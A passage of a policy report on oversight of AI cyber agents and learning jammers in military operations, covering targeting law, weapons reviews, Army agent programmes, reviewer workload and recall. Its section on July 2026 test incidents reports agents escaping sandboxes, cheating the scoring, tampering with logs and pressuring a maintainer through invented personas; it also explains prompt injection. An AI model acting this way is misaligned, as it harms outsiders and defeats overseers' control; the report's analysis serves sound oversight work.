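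Staff then have to validate the target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the Pentagon's manual on this work. A target can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something "virtual", such as a website, but it can't be the adversary as a whole. A terrorist network is an adversary, but a front company that ships weapons to it could be a target. To validate a target, staff must connect its function to the commander's objectives and check that attacking it would be lawful.

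This procedure assumes that staff are reviewing a specific target. If the order describes a type of system, such as air-defence computers, somebody still has to decide which machines fit the description. If an AI agent makes that decision, it carries out part of the validation itself.

Staff also check the target against a no-strike list of places and things that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A separate list covers lawful targets with conditions attached, such as a bridge that friendly troops will need later. Planners can mark a hospital building on a map, but its patient records may be on a rented server in another city that also holds other customers' data. So for a cyber operation, someone has to turn the list of buildings into a list of networks and keep it up to date.

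The next task is to estimate side effects. The manual that Aftergood describes treats unintended harm as lawful if it isn't excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Analysts can estimate a bomb's effects from its blast and the surrounding buildings, but the effects of disabling a computer depend on what else relies on it, which an outsider may not know. Estimating them is harder still when an agent could take several routes, since each could affect different people. An approving officer should see the estimate for the worst plausible route as well as the most likely one.

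Rules of engagement set further conditions. They might forbid changes to civilian data or require operators to seek approval again before entering a network outside the plan. Military lawyers advise on all this. The Cove suggests that a lawyer first check whether the target is lawful using evidence that does not come from the AI. That would be a good rule for cyber operations, because one model might propose the target, map its network and estimate the side effects, and a single mistake could affect all three.

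Finally, a commander with the necessary authority gives the order. In a traditional operation, human operators make the remaining choices and can stop to ask questions when something looks wrong. An AI agent may make those choices without anyone seeing them.

The pace of modern targeting puts every step under time pressure. Retired General Michael Kurilla describes a system at US Central Command that could strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Many people share the work, and these were mostly physical strikes, but Cyber Command's plan to prepare targets faster with AI could leave its reviewers similarly short of time. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine reportedly goes further by letting AI start some strikes, which a human can veto.

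### Frequencies that nobody may jam

Approval is simpler for jamming than for cyber operations. The 2012 directive did not apply to "traditional electronic warfare", so jamming a radar did not need the White House review that hacking into it might have needed. According to Pomerleau, Army units carried out jamming and hacking under the same kinds of orders and rules of engagement. But jamming is also restricted by a list of frequencies that friendly forces must not jam, a safeguard that cyber operations lack.

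*The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, from an older US Army manual, explains that commanders draw up the restricted frequency list by time and place and maintain it throughout a battle. Some frequencies are "taboo", and *EW Estimate and Annex*, an Army training text, lists as examples the frequencies used for medical evacuation, for friendly air-defence warnings and for purposes that treaties protect. "Protected" frequencies are those that friendly troops need for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy ones that intelligence staff are listening to and don't want jammed.

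Commanders can lift even a taboo for a set period. Another training text, *Control Mechanisms*, describes centralised "on-off control", which lets a commander start or stop jamming immediately.

A learning jammer could follow such a list very reliably. A frequency is a number, so software can check each planned transmission against the list and block any on a listed frequency in far less time than a radar takes to react. The software doesn't need information about what the frequency is used for. Engineers would need to leave a margin around each entry because a jammer's power can spill into neighbouring frequencies, but they can measure this spillover before the flight.

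The list protects only the frequencies on it. Its main purpose is to keep open the frequencies essential to the battle, so those used by a nearby taxi company or mobile network may not appear. A drone that has lost contact will also keep using an old list after the commander has changed it. If a drone carries the guarded frequencies, whoever recovers its wreckage could find out which enemy signals the Americans were listening to. Planners might therefore leave those frequencies off the drone's list, but the jammer could then learn to jam one of them.

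### Novotny's account

In an April 2026 interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, argued that existing military rules already covered the risk of AI harming civilians. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". He said staff would test the model to make sure it did what they told it to. He also said the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then find that it had switched something on by mistake.

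Novotny is right that existing rules apply, since a commander has the same duties to civilians whatever weapon is involved. But as Lyngaas points out, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions without explicitly limiting where they may use AI to make them.

His claim about hospitals and schools is more doubtful. In February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Iran and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. When Lyngaas wrote about it that May, the Pentagon was investigating, and it was unclear whether AI had played any part. The strike is therefore not evidence against AI targeting, but it does show that armed forces can fail to protect a school, even though a school stays in one place and appears on satellite images. A school's server is harder to find, and its owner can move it to another provider in an afternoon.

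Novotny's promise to keep a human in the loop may mean that nobody will release a tool without a deliberate order, which any disciplined force should be able to ensure. It may instead mean that a person will always be able to intervene. That would rule out operating on networks with no outside connection, where the Army wants its planned ECHOTRIBBLE software to work. Axios reported that Cyber Command was testing different levels of human oversight, so it may not have settled on one. Novotny made the promise in an interview, and it does not bind his successor.

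Other officials have been vaguer. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, told a House committee the same month that AI would automate cyber work in "lower risk areas" and free specialists for harder tasks. She promised "appropriate safeguards" but did not name any. Starting with low-risk work is sensible as long as the people who rate the risk consider what other systems an agent could reach from where it starts.

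### A filter that is right 99 percent of the time

Novotny's remaining safeguard is testing, and a hypothetical example shows how demanding the tests would have to be. Suppose that an agent carries a filter to recognise protected machines, such as those of hospitals, and that it recognises 99 percent of them. The network it enters contains 50. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is

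1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent. With 500 protected machines, the chance is more than 99 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent for the original 50, the filter could miss only about one machine in 5,000. Testers would need roughly 15,000 realistic trials without a single miss to be 95 percent confident that it was that good.

The agent may not attack every machine that the filter misses. If it disabled only one in ten of those, the chance of harming at least one of the 50 would fall to about 5 percent.

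The errors might not be independent, either. A hospital's computers often run the same specialised software, so a filter that fails to recognise one may fail to recognise them all. In the extreme case, there is a 99 percent chance that it misses none and a 1 percent chance that it misses all 50. The filter still misses half a machine on average, but the rare failure could now shut down an entire hospital. A commander who sees only the 99 percent figure can't tell which risk they are accepting.

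Reversing the rule, so that the agent acts only on machines that planners have approved, would be safer because the agent would spare unfamiliar machines by default. It could still harm a hospital by mistaking one of its computers for an approved machine, or by disabling an approved machine that the hospital depends on without the planners' knowledge. It would also leave alone any military computer that the opponent installed after planners drew up the list, which is a serious drawback for an air force that needs a radar network switched off that night.

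### What the law counts as an attack

Many of the legal rules that protect civilians in war apply only to "attacks". Commanders may direct attacks only at military targets, must call off an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm, and must take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Lawyers generally judge whether an act is violent by its results, so someone who hacks a dam's controls and opens its gates to flood a valley has carried out an attack, even though they only typed commands.

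Governments disagree about whether an operation that stops a system from working without physically damaging it is an attack. The United States holds that existing international law applies in cyberspace but acknowledges that some matters are unsettled, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2020)*. Israel considers an operation an attack only if planners expect physical damage. France also includes operations that cause a loss of function if the victim has to act to restore the system, such as by reinstalling its software. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that disabling a computer can also be an attack.

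Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, took a position in between. They would count loss of function when the owner has to replace physical parts.

| Effect | If an attack requires physical damage | If loss of function is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A pump runs too fast and breaks | Attack | Attack |
| A radar's computer needs a new part before it will start | Arguable | Attack |
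| A server works again once engineers reinstall its software | Not an attack | Attack |
| A jammer blinds a radar for ten minutes | Not an attack | Usually not an attack |

Most jamming falls below the threshold because the receiver is undamaged and works again once the jammer stops. Exceptions include using a microwave weapon to burn out a radar's circuits, which causes physical damage, and jamming an airliner's navigation in bad weather, which could foreseeably kill people.

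Below that line, the law still requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to respect hospitals and medical units. But the rule against excessive civilian harm applies only to attacks. Under the narrower definition, an agent that took a town's payment system offline for a week might not break that rule, however many people could not buy food.

The same uncertainty affects political promises. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the "use of force", but does not define the term, which has a separate meaning in the UN Charter. The directive covers some jammers but exempts cyber weapons. Lyngaas reported a narrower assurance from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That could be true of almost every jammer and cyber agent, however much freedom it had, because most of them do not kill anyone. The assurance does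 not cover an agent that decides whose computers to disable.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

A weapons review is a legal check on a weapon before anyone proposes a particular attack with it. Additional Protocol I requires its parties, including Britain and Australia, to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party but has its own review policy, and US Air Force review rules have covered cyber capabilities as well as weapons since 2011. A cyber weapon that is exempt from Directive 3000.09 can therefore still need a lawyer's approval.

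The reviewers ask whether the law prohibits the weapon, whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They can answer these questions for a script by reading the code and running it on a copy of the intended target. For an AI agent, the answers depend partly on the model that directs it, and reviewers can test that model's behaviour in only a sample of situations.

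A jammer that learns in flight changes after its review, and replacing an agent's model changes the system more abruptly. The Cove discusses whether AI systems that recommend targets need a new review when their developers update, retrain or replace the model, and urges Australia's defence department to publish a rule on when to repeat the review. The treaty duty applies to "new" weapons, so lawyers have to decide how much a system can change before it becomes a new one. A model that selects targets differently, or can find and use flaws that the old one could not, should count as new even if the software's interface and name stay the same.

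American policy favours changing models often. Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command was building infrastructure to let operators switch between models from any supplier, even an "open-source made-in-China model". In June 2026 the White House ordered defence and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing procedures within 120 days so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several companies. If a legal review took months, the models would be out of date by the time it finished.

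Reviewers could save time by examining the fixed limits around the agent thoroughly and giving each new model a shorter, standard set of tests. They would carry out a full review if the agent gained new tools or a new kind of target. They would still have to retest the limits with every model, because a more capable one may get round a restriction that stopped its predecessor. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 is a reason to take this risk seriously.

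### Is it control if nobody can foresee the path?

Supporters of advance approval can compare a cyber agent to a missile. A ship's crew may be unable to recall a missile after firing it, yet few people would say that it was outside human control. Someone chose the target, knew roughly what the warhead would do and decided that the result was worth the risk. On this view, a person who releases a cyber agent against a chosen target makes the same kind of decision, and requiring approval for each later step would add delay without improving the choice that matters most.

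The comparison with a missile suits a jammer with a fixed library, or a worm that carries out written instructions on one type of equipment, but it is weaker for an agent that runs on a language model. Engineers can test-fire a missile many times and predict its path from physics, and the flight usually lasts minutes. An agent may pass through computers that nobody knew about when the commander gave the order, and it may spend days inside a network, long enough for the war to change.

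Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that armed forces need a certain "confidence level" that an autonomous system will stay within the law. They can have that confidence without predicting every step, but they need evidence of how the system behaves when it meets something unexpected. A list of past successes on one practice network would not provide that evidence.

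Approving an AI operation in advance differs from giving orders to soldiers, though a supporter might compare the two because commanders constantly give orders without foreseeing how subordinates will carry them out. A general who tells a patrol to capture a bridge does not approve each turn in the road, but the soldiers have trained for years, share the general's understanding of what a hospital is, and can face trial for crimes. The general can also judge from experience what they will do when the plan fails, while nobody has that experience with a model that arrived last month.

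On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme for hacking operations by private companies (Chertoff 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). A company would need the government's written approval before an operation that affected other people's systems, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *License to Hack* that using AI agents would make an operation more likely to exceed what officials had approved, and that the company could lose its bond as a result. The risk of losing money gives a company a direct reason to set tight limits. A military unit faces no such financial penalty, although its commander can be disciplined.

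Advance approval gives the approving officer real control, but only over what the officer could assess beforehand. If an agent is aimed at a particular computer, the officer can assess the target and the intended effect, but not an unforeseen route to the target, and the route can determine who gets hurt. It would be misleading to call the entire operation human-controlled because a person signed the order.

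### Limits that would make the approval meaningful

A commander can narrow the gap by approving limits on where the agent can go, as well as its aim. The commander would still not know which path the agent would take within those limits.

| Limit | Learning jammer | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Transmits only during a set period | Stops after a set number of hours and needs a new order to continue |
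| Place | Works only inside a set area, with its antenna pointed away from towns | Enters only listed networks, including those it passes through |
| Target | Jams only radars that match an approved description | Acts only on listed machines that it has identified in two independent ways |
| Method | Uses approved techniques and frequencies, up to a maximum power | Uses approved techniques, makes a limited number of copies and causes only effects that the owner can reverse |

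The limits work best together. A short time limit does little if an agent can reach a thousand networks in an hour. The restriction on copying matters because past malware has spread far beyond the systems its makers meant to target.

Someone also has to enforce the limits approved before the operation. A written instruction to a language model to avoid hospitals is weak protection, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. Separate software that blocks forbidden actions is better. Engineers can build that fairly easily into a jammer, because it belongs to the air force that flies it. This is harder with a cyber agent, which may run on the opponent's computer, where the opponent can change the clock, alter the software or imitate an approved machine. Designers can make the destructive part of the code run only on a machine with the expected configuration, but that relies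 on good intelligence about the target.

These limits would make agents fail more often. If the opponent replaces a server on the night of an operation, a strictly limited agent will do nothing, while a freer one might find the replacement and disable it. Armed forces want agents largely for that flexibility, so they will be tempted to describe the target loosely and allow any method that works. If they can still reach the agent over the network, they don't have to choose between flexibility and control. The agent can report that the server has gone and wait while an officer decides about the new one, much as the people behind the 2025 espionage campaign paused their AI at a few important steps. If they can't reach the agent, a commander who wants to keep control has to accept that it will sometimes do nothing.

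## Supervising and stopping systems during an operation

People can still control an AI agent or a jammer after releasing it if they can see what it is doing and stop it in time. The best public account of how a military force tries to do this comes from US Army Cyber Command. It mostly describes agents that protect the Army's own networks, and those agents are much easier to supervise than agents inside an opponent's networks.

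### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train AI agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that a team of eight to ten soldiers and civilians took about 45 days to produce agents that copied how people work. Each agent fills a human role, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who checks individual computers for signs of an intruder). By August, agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day.

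The agents train to the same standard as the people who do those jobs. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that a trained agent carries out a mission while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains. According to DefenseScoop, agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the live network.

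Supervisors already know what good work in these jobs looks like, so they should notice when an agent starts doing something else. But a test written for people leaves out whatever the examiners assume everyone knows. Examiners testing network analysts have no reason to check whether a candidate understands that a hospital's computers matter more than an office printer, so an agent could pass without understanding this.

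A governance board within the command decides what the agents may do alone. Roman reported in 2025 on what is apparently the same board, whose first case was a document-review tool. Ceder (2026) writes in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that staff watch an agent perform a routine task, and the board then decides whether the agent may continue unsupervised. Every team of agents also checks in with a human team each day.

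Approving an agent's tasks one by one is sensible, because an agent that sorts records reliably may be poor at judging which computer to disconnect. But the Army does not appear to have published what evidence the board requires, which tasks it has approved or how it would withdraw permission.

In August, Eubank described people as "in and on the loop". In October, he said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". A daily check-in can't put a human in the loop for an agent that may act thousands of times between check-ins. Staff may also approve important actions as they come up, but Eubank did not specify which actions.

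The agents' speed makes their work hard to check. According to Eubank, an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (about 130 working days). If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person would need 13 working days to check two days of the agent's work.

Eubank said in October that no agent had "strayed to this point", and he credited a "tight framework". This is encouraging, but the agents had been working for only a few months, in narrow jobs. The command has also avoided the most advanced commercial models, partly because of their cost. More capable models might get around limits that have worked so far, and the command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

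### From defence to attack

Eubank often includes attack when he lists what his agents and their supervisors do. His task force has built agents that work as exploitation analysts, and other agents play the intruder in exercises against American networks. The agents' skills would carry over to a real attack, but much of the supervision would not carry over with them.

Because the Army owns the networks it defends, it can record everything an agent does there, disconnect a computer and restore it from a backup. An agent in an opponent's network has to send its records out, and every message gives the defenders a chance to detect the agent. ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack software, would send few messages and conceal them, according to Bot Mutiny. Closer supervision would require more messages, which would make the software easier to detect.

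Mistakes would also be harder to correct than with a defensive agent. A soldier whose computer a defensive agent wrongly blocks can call the help desk, but the owner of a computer disabled by an attack agent may not know whom to call. ECHOTRIBBLE would also remove itself when it finished, so its trainers would have no records to learn from unless it had already sent them back.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute, describes a vicious circle that slows progress on such problems. Commanders do not trust agents they can't understand, so they delay using them, but officials need experience of agents in use to write good rules. Starting on the Army's own network is a reasonable way to break the circle, though officials may then take a good record in defence as proof that the agents are ready to attack.

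### Who accepts the risk?

On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Army brought executives from 14 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on cyber defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had led to a cyber war in 2027. The opponent's AI was attacking Army networks continuously and adapting to each defence faster than people could respond.

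The exercise was closer to a seminar than a step-by-step simulation of the attacks, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Each executive suggested a response, and officers asked questions. The exercise therefore produced no evidence on whether autonomous defence works, but it did show which questions the Army found hardest.

Eubank came away with 19 points, none of which was a product. He told reporters that the most important was that "we've got to determine risk acceptance" for AI agents. In the armed forces, accepting a risk means that someone with the authority to accept it knows what might go wrong, decides to proceed and answers for the result. An agent can take the risky action, but nobody can discipline or demote it afterwards. Eubank said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk". He was describing who answers for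 the agents' actions, and a commander can answer for thousands of actions without having seen any.

Eubank and his staff began work on a "risk continuum" that would give agents more freedom as the situation got worse. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that the Army might accept a different level of risk in a conflict than in peacetime. The argument for this is good in defence, because an agent that wrongly cuts off a few computers may do less harm than an intruder who gets through. But the pressure to relax supervision would be greatest in a crisis, when staff are tired and a mistake could make the conflict worse. If the Army wants such a scale, it should define the steps in peacetime and name the officer who may order each one.

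Officials told Axios that the exercise was about defending Army networks, not using AI to attack. Applying the same continuum to attack agents would be more dangerous, because the extra risk would also fall on civilians in other countries who had no say in it.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin, one result of the exercise, is a pilot for a group of agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the requirements the Army published in August would let the agents take seven kinds of action, from temporarily blocking traffic to repairing software flaws, and would require the system to keep a complete record of each action.

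Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" for how sure the software must be before it responds at a given level. They could use a master kill switch to stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an undo function to reverse commands the agents had already given.

These controls are much more concrete than a promise of human oversight. A threshold is also an easy way to put the risk continuum into practice, since an administrator could lower it in wartime so that the agents act on weaker evidence. An opponent might exploit the lower threshold by staging false alarms until the agents disconnect the Army's own computers. The undo function could reconnect them, but it couldn't make up for orders a unit missed in the meantime.

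In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh says the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously". So the Army has not yet given up human approval of these responses, but it has said openly that it might. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 applicants for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total.

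An attack agent could keep an audit trail and apply a threshold too, but the kill switch and the undo function depend on access to the affected machines. The Army has access to its own network, whereas an attacker may lose access as soon as the attack succeeds, because shutting down a computer also cuts off the route into it.

Agents can become a weakness. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that if an opponent attacks vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed". Dotterrer and colleagues explain that a language model processes its orders and the material it reads as a single stream of text, with no dependable way to tell them apart. An opponent can therefore plant text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. This matters especially for attack agents because they read the enemy's files.

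### How many people would supervision take?

Suppose a force runs 1,000 agents. Each agent takes six consequential actions an hour, such as entering a new machine or changing a setting, and a person needs two minutes to review each action.

1,000 × 6 × 2 = 12,000 minutes of review per hour = 200 reviewers

The force needs 200 reviewers on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 of them, the force must employ about 840 reviewers. Even that number leaves no slack for requests that arrive unevenly, so agents would have to wait whenever several came at once.

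The force could instead have software select only 1 percent of the actions for human review. Two reviewers can handle the resulting 60 actions an hour, but they see only what the software selects. Suppose one action in 10,000 would cause serious harm, or about 14 a day, and the software flags 90 percent of those. About 13 a day would reach a reviewer, and one or two would go ahead without review.

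Checking whether the software misses harmful actions is difficult. The reviewers could look at 100 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day, but only about one in 100,000 would be harmful, so on average they would need nearly three years to find the first. A better method is to insert fake harmful actions and count how many the software flags, much as airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray screens to test their staff. This test depends on how well the fakes match real mistakes, and the testers may not think of the one that an agent eventually makes.

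Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched its records for incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken one person about 150 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but a model might overlook the same things as the model it is checking.

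A force can avoid much of this by running fewer agents. With 20 agents instead of 1,000, four reviewers could look at every consequential action. Twenty agents would probably be enough for an attack on one air-defence network, though not for a campaign against hundreds of targets at once.

### Automation bias

Even when an action reaches a person for review, they may approve it without much thought. This can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. In the example above, only about one in 110 of the flagged actions would be harmful. If reviewers had grown used to approving everything and missed a fifth of the harmful ones, the number of harmful actions going ahead each day would rise from between one and two to about four.

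*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how much people rely on AI advice. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

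This was a survey of the public, so trained operators might behave differently. But training does not necessarily solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a small trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. The doctors were free to reject the model's advice and had the knowledge to do so. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received unaltered advice.

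A cyber operator may be in a weaker position than those doctors, who could read the whole case, because the operator often knows the opponent's network only through what the agent reports. Army Cyber Command planned to teach its staff in September what AI can and can't do. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a short course might make some people trust AI more, so the command should also test its reviewers with faulty recommendations.

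Dotterrer and colleagues point out that AI agents may reduce the errors people make under stress, and cite research suggesting that the law of war does not always require a human in the loop. That is a fair argument for letting software veto an attack that a tired officer has approved, but a much weaker one for removing the officer, because the two can check each other.

### Calling an agent back

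A commander who notices a mistake cannot stop an agent on an isolated network, because no message can reach it. ECHOTRIBBLE is meant to work on such networks, and it would keep operating within its original limits even if the war had ended.

An agent that copies itself is even harder to stop. Suppose it has made 1,000 copies and a stop order reaches 99 percent of them. If the remaining ten double in number every hour, there will be 1,280 after seven hours. As Stanciuc describes it, ECHOTRIBBLE would also adapt each copy to the device it runs on, so a tool that finds one kind of copy might miss the others.

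Two older attacks, neither of which used AI, spread far beyond their targets. By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Most suffered little harm because the destructive code ran only when it detected the particular equipment it was designed to attack. But the spread exposed the worm, and anyone who found a copy could study it.

NotPetya had no such check, and whoever released it could not have called it back, though they may not have wanted to. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which Russia denies. The malware spread by itself and made computers unusable at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other companies, even some in Russia. An American government estimate put the damage at about $10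 billion.

The comparison suggests that controlling where the damage happens matters more than controlling where the software goes, though both matter. An AI agent might recognise its target better than Stuxnet did, because it can examine an unfamiliar machine instead of comparing it with a fixed description. It might also reason its way to a false match. Stuxnet could not reinterpret its instructions, which made it less flexible but easier to predict.

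Designers can make an agent stop by default. Each copy could carry a permission that expires after a few hours, and shut down unless its operators renew it. Operators would not have to find every copy, since any they had lost contact with would shut down on its own. On an isolated network, where no renewal can arrive, the length of the first permission is the longest time the agent can run. The commander can at least choose that length according to the risk, which is very different for eight hours than for eight months.

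### When jamming cuts the operator's link

An operator who steers a drone by radio can change its target or call off the attack until the last moment, unless the enemy jams the link. Engineers have to decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses the link.

| After losing contact, the drone | Who has chosen the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home or lands | Nobody, as there is no attack | The enemy can defeat it simply by jamming |
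| Continues to the target the operator had selected | The operator | Nobody can call it off if civilians arrive |
| Searches for a target of a type that planners described | Planners chose the type, and the drone chooses the individual | A mistaken identification goes uncorrected |

The first option preserves human control but makes the drone useless wherever the enemy jams heavily, so forces that face constant jamming have a strong reason to choose another. In Ukraine, some drones already continue towards a selected target after losing the link to their operator.

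Armed forces can counter jamming with fibre-optic cable as well as with autonomy. Both sides in the war in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin cable, which carries the operator's commands over a link that radio jamming can't block. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it lets the operator keep control where a radio link would fail.

A force that uses jamming should consider how it affects the opponent's control of its systems, as well as the force's control of its own. Jamming protects everyone nearby if the enemy's drones return home when they lose contact. But if the drones start searching for targets by themselves, jamming removes the person who might have called off an attack, perhaps over a town.

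A person would need minutes to approve every trial that a learning jammer runs in less than two seconds. The crew can therefore watch only the overall result and switch the jammer off if something looks wrong. This works quite well on a crewed aircraft, because jamming stops as soon as the transmitter is off. On a drone that has lost contact, a timer has to switch the jammer off instead.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

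In July 2026 two organisations with great expertise in AI lost control of agents they were testing. One was OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face's network. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days of work at OpenAI.

Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised shared message board. Agents used it to coordinate the attack over several days. Greenblatt adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

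The message board shows why supervising agents one at a time can fail. A reviewer who sees one action by one agent may find nothing wrong with it, even though it is part of a plan that many agents share. The attempted tampering also shows why supervisors need a record that the agents cannot alter. Such a record is easy to keep on one's own servers but difficult to keep on a captured laptop.

The other organisation was Britain's AI Security Institute, whose agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's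 Claude Mythos 5. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people online to press its maintainer to accept it.

The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Its staff's job is to test dangerous models, so a busy military unit might not notice any sooner.

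The agents' task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, so giving an agent a narrow task doesn't guarantee that it will leave outsiders alone. A list of forbidden actions might also fail if the agent misjudges what the list covers.

Instructions can also fail because they are wrong. Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests where an outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. A military agent could likewise be told that a network belongs entirely to the enemy when a hospital rents part of it. The agent would then harm the hospital even if it followed its orders perfectly.

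These cases show the risk of relying on written instructions alone to keep an agent within its limits. Technical barriers may not be enough either, since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes. A force would need several independent barriers and people to check that each one still works.

### How a military operation would differ

Some differences from these tests would make a military agent safer. A force might use a small, specialised model that is less inventive than those tested. It could run a handful of agents, give each a single task and rehearse the operation for months. A commander also has lawyers, intelligence staff and a chain of command, which a test engineer does not normally consult before starting a test.

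Other differences would make a military agent more dangerous. The agents in July had no orders to attack outside organisations, so any such attack showed that something had gone wrong. A military agent would have orders to break into other people's computers, so its supervisors would have to spot the wrong break-in among many intended ones, probably with less information than OpenAI had. Like the agents in the British and Anthropic tests, it would also run without the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work.

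A mistake could also have worse consequences. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that a government AI agent that got out of control might harm bystanders, interfere with other American operations or push a dispute towards open conflict. Hugging Face could talk to OpenAI and learn that the attack had been an accident, but a government that found American attack software in its power grid would have little reason to believe the same explanation.

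The article recommends realistic tests, live monitoring, tamper-proof logs and a built-in way to shut an agent down. It proposes these for private companies that hack on the government's behalf, but they would suit armed forces just as well. It also recommends telling Congress about any operation that exceeds its limits. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons, though probably not with cyber agents. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute published what went wrong in July, so outsiders could study it. If a military agent attacked the wrong network, the record would probably be secret, and other units might repeat the mistake because they had never heard of it.

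## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Many of the AI models that armed forces use come from companies that developed them for civilian customers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 contracts under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build military prototypes for up to $200 million. A supplier can forbid uses that a military's own rules allow. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over two such limits, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Suppliers' published military terms put few limits on cyber-attack or jamming.

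### How a supplier restricts a model

Suppliers set written rules for how customers may use their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced a new section that prohibits customers from maliciously breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate filters that block some requests or answers in real time. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company monitors customers and can suspend those who break the rules, but some customers can apply for looser safeguards for cyber work. Suppliers can also decide who gets access to a model.

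How well these methods work depends largely on whose computers run the model.

| Method | Model runs on the supplier's computers | Military runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | The supplier may notice a breach and end access | The terms still apply, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Training to refuse | Works, though users can sometimes get round it | Works until somebody retrains the model |
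| Filters | The supplier runs and updates them | Work only if the military keeps them switched on |
| Monitoring | The supplier can watch for misuse | The supplier sees nothing |
| Choosing customers | The supplier can withdraw the model | The supplier cannot easily take the model back |

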